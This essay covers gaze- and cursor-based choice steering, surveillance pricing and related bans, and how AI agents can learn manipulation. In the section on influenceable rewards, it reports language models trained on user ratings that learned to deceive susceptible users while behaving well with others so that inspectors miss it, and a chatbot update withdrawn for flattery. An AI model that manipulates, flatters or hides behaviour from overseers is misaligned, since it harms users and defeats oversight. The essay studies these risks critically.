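A program that tracks a person's eyes can try to steer their choice by timing when it asks for a decision, without changing the page. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, did this with statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable". Two answers appeared on the screen, and the program secretly picked one at random as the target. Once the person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the answers vanished and the person had to choose. The 20 participants chose the target in 58.2% of trials. In a second version, 21 people could also answer before the program prompted them. They chose the target in 55.4% of the trials where it did prompt them.

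These figures leave out trials in which three seconds passed before the person had looked at both answers for long enough. Leaving those trials out can make the timing seem to affect choices even if it doesn't. Suppose the timing has no effect, and a person has already made up their mind on 100 questions. The target matches their view on 50 of them. They look at it a lot, and 45 of these trials trigger the prompt. On the other 50, they look mostly at the answer they prefer, and only 30 trigger it. The person chose the target in 45 of the 75 prompted trials, or 60%, compared with 50% of all 100 trials.

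Newell and Le Pelley raised this objection in 2018. In their own replication, the effect on moral questions disappeared once they counted every trial. Spivey, one of the original researchers, tried again with Falandays in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (2020). They tested 56 students on moral questions that had split a pilot group roughly evenly, and on factual questions and matters of opinion that they had not balanced this way.

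| Test | Target chosen, leaving out time-outs | Target chosen, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, moral questions | 58.2% | 54% |
| Falandays and Spivey, moral questions | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, other questions | 65.7% | 49.0% |

The last row supports the critics. Leaving out the time-outs produces the largest apparent effect in the table, even though the timing made no difference on those questions. For the balanced moral questions, the 52.3% result was significant in a simple test but not in one that allowed for differences between people and between questions.

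In *The Power of Attention*, Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) ran into the same selection problem when they interrupted 116 people. In a second study, with 100 people, they instead showed the answers one at a time, in a pattern copied from the eye movements of earlier participants who had chosen freely. People tended to choose the answer they saw last, but guiding their attention changed only about 1.2% of choices, less than the few percentage points in the meta-analysis of attention experiments described earlier.

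Choices can also be steered without an eye tracker. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, altered the mouse so that moving it ten pixels away from the target shifted the cursor by only 4.5. They report a small but significant effect on people's answers, including on questions where most people already leaned one way. Their simulations suggest why this might work more widely than timing a prompt. The slowed cursor affects every trial, whereas the timed prompt never appears for someone who looks at only one answer.

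Outside the laboratory, an effect of two percentage points would be hard for any one person to notice, but a large shop could profit from it. If the effect applied to purchases, it would change about 23 of every 1,000 evenly balanced choices. The customers would lose little by their own standards, since they were nearly indifferent, but the shop might earn far more from one product than the other. The shop could also use a log to find those customers, because slow decisions and repeated switching between options are signs of a close call. None of these experiments targeted people that way, so the effect on people picked for their indecision could be larger.

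### Acting on hesitation

*Surveillance pricing* means using data about a person to decide which price or discount they see. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered eight companies to explain the pricing tools they offer to sellers. In January 2025 its staff published early findings based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey.

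According to the staff, such tools can record whether a shopper highlights a product's name with the mouse, how far they scroll and how much of a video they watch. The staff also list mouse movement and inactivity among the signals a company might use to infer what a shopper wants. In one of their examples, a visitor to a betting site stays on the homepage longer than expected, or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The site responds with a pop-up about popular sporting events to get them to stay and place a bet.

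That gambler is hypothetical, like all the examples in the findings, because the FTC is not allowed to reveal the companies' confidential information. The findings therefore show what vendors' tools can do, but not that any shop raised a price because of a cursor movement. The FTC's press release says that retailers "can" track and use mouse movements to tailor prices, but it also quotes Lina Khan, the agency's chair at the time, as saying that they "frequently" use personal information, down to mouse movements, to set prices. The published findings don't support Khan's claim.

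Several vendors said their tools increased revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed increases of 1–4% in profit margins. These are the vendors' own figures for whole products, so they don't measure how much cursor data contributes. Some vendors denied that their tools set individual prices. The vendors had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothes shops, online casinos and sports betting companies.

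Two of the five commissioners opposed publication. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected that the majority had rushed out summaries of a couple of months' documents instead of studying them carefully. Ferguson became chair that month and cancelled the agency's request for public comments on surveillance pricing, according to CDP Institute's *New FTC Chair Doesn’t Want Comments on Surveillance Pricing* (2025).

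Hesitation could also get a person a lower price. In another of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers who might stop buying. A booking site that did the same might offer flight A for $290 to a traveller whose cursor moves towards the close button, and charge $310 to one who goes straight to A and stays there. The eager traveller would pay $20 more because of their log, which would give people a reason to hesitate on purpose.

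### Bans on personalised prices

American states and cities have started to ban surveillance pricing without waiting for proof of how common it is. New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July 2026. It covers personal data collected online and data from sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also stopped shops from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year, presumably because the labels let them change prices from one minute to the next. New York's legislature passed a bill in June, which Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* described as potentially the third statewide ban.

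Cities followed, and Seattle's ban became law in October. In November the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a bill with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. A policy analyst at Consumer Reports who had worked on the bill said New Yorkers would no longer have to guess whether "what they are hovering over online" affects the price they see.

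The New York City bill exempts discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", such as loyalty schemes and student prices. A secret $20 discount for travellers who hesitate would probably not qualify, because nobody else would know about it. But a ban on personalised prices doesn't cover the betting site in the FTC's example, because the pop-up changes only what the visitor looks at and when, not the odds or prices. It doesn't cover a page that delays some cells by a second either, for the same reason.

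### Rewards that an agent can influence

An AI agent can learn to steer users during training, even if no seller plans it. Suppose an agent can describe flights in a plain style that takes 20 seconds to read or a rambling one that leaves the price until the end and takes 45. The agent starts by using each style half the time, and its developers reward it for dwell time, hoping to encourage interesting answers. Each round of training multiplies the weight of a style by e^(0.02 × seconds), which is 1.49 for the plain style and 2.46 for the rambling one. The agent rambles 62% of the time after one round and 92% after five.

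Before training, a long look may have been a fair sign of interest, because the agent wasn't trying to get one. Once the agent is rewarded for long looks, they no longer are. Even without such a reward, an agent that prints layovers in red learns little from seeing the traveller look at them, because the colour may have drawn the look.

Language models have learned to exploit user ratings, a more deliberate signal than where people look. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, an inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations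 would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

These users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often such tactics would work on real people. But a milder version of the problem has occurred in a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model flatter people excessively. The company said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

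Gaze and cursor records could make the problem worse, because people have less control over where they look than over the ratings they give. The records might also help a model identify susceptible users. Chang and colleagues' experiment with cursor-based labels could not have revealed either effect, because the workers read existing answers. The danger arises when a model writes new answers and is trained again on how people look at them.

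Over a longer period, a system could also gain by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to make its users' tastes easier to satisfy. Similarly, a travel agent might gradually lead its user to prefer one airline, whose flights it can always find. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating such shifts before anyone uses the system. They train a model of users on past records, simulate how tastes would change under a new recommender, and penalise the recommender for pushing them outside a range the designers consider safe. In simulations, this prevented manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement.

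### Telling help from manipulation

One of Carroll and colleagues' suggestions is to define the range of safe shifts by how people's tastes would develop without the system's interference. This works badly for an assistant whose job is to inform. The first-time hiker who learns what lug depth is will want different boots, and would not have changed their mind if left alone. A booking page also has no neutral version to compare with, because the flights must appear in some order. Their later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), compared eight definitions of what a system that can influence preferences should aim for. Each one either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

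*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking at whether the system has an incentive to change someone's behaviour, whether it acts as though it intends to, whether the person is unaware of it, and whether it harms them. The one-second delay shows why unawareness alone is not enough to call an influence manipulative. Almost nobody recognised the delay, yet Reeck and her co-authors hope designers will use such methods to help people save for retirement. A payday lender could apply the same delay to the opposite moves to make borrowers less patient.

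A designer could run an experiment to get some evidence of whether the agent's highlights help users. Suppose the agent highlights layovers for a random half of its users. If those users book different flights and cancel or complain less often than the other half, the highlight probably helped them. If they book flights that earn the agent's owner more commission and then cancel more often, it probably didn't. This test requires a measure of regret that is harder for the agent to influence than where people look, and it would miss harm that people never discover.

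Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect, so they could cover an agent that learned to manipulate people in training. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

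However, the ban applies only if a manipulative technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Getting a traveller to spend $20 more on a flight would almost certainly not meet these conditions. The betting pop-up might meet them if the site aimed it at people in financial trouble, but a regulator would have to show the harm.

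### Warning people with the same record

The cursor movement that could trigger a betting pop-up could also trigger an offer to take a break. An agent that works for the user could apply everything in this section in reverse. If a page demands an answer while the user is still switching between options, the agent could hold the purchase until they have finished. If the user is comparing loans, it could show the total costs side by side.

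An overlooked fee is the simplest case. Suppose 30 of 100 travellers book without opening the cell for baggage fees, and 6 of those 30 would choose another flight if they saw the fee. An agent with a log of opened cells could warn only the 30, and one warning in five would change a booking. Without the log, it would have to warn all 100 to reach the same six, so only about one warning in seventeen would change a booking, and most people would learn to ignore the warnings. Webcam eye tracking would work less well because it is too imprecise to show whether someone read the fee.

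Showing people information they skipped can change what they do, even when the choice doesn't affect their own money. Civai, Capraro and Polonio studied whether people respond to an injustice by punishing the offender or compensating the victim. People tended to look for the information that matched their preference, such as the offender's payoff if they wanted to punish. Showing them the victim's payoff instead changed their behaviour. An agent could likewise show a traveller who reads only prices the details they skipped. But that would also influence the choice, and whoever decides which facts count as overlooked has some of the power a manipulative seller would want.

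A law that makes sellers show the full price from the start would protect everyone from hidden fees, with no need to record what people look at. A log is more useful for facts that matter to only some people, such as whether the layover airport has step-free access, since no page can put all of these at the top. The traveller must also be able to trust the agent. A company that earns commission on the flights its agent books has a reason to warn people about some airlines' fees and not others', and it could use a log of what each traveller overlooks to work out which warnings it could leave out.
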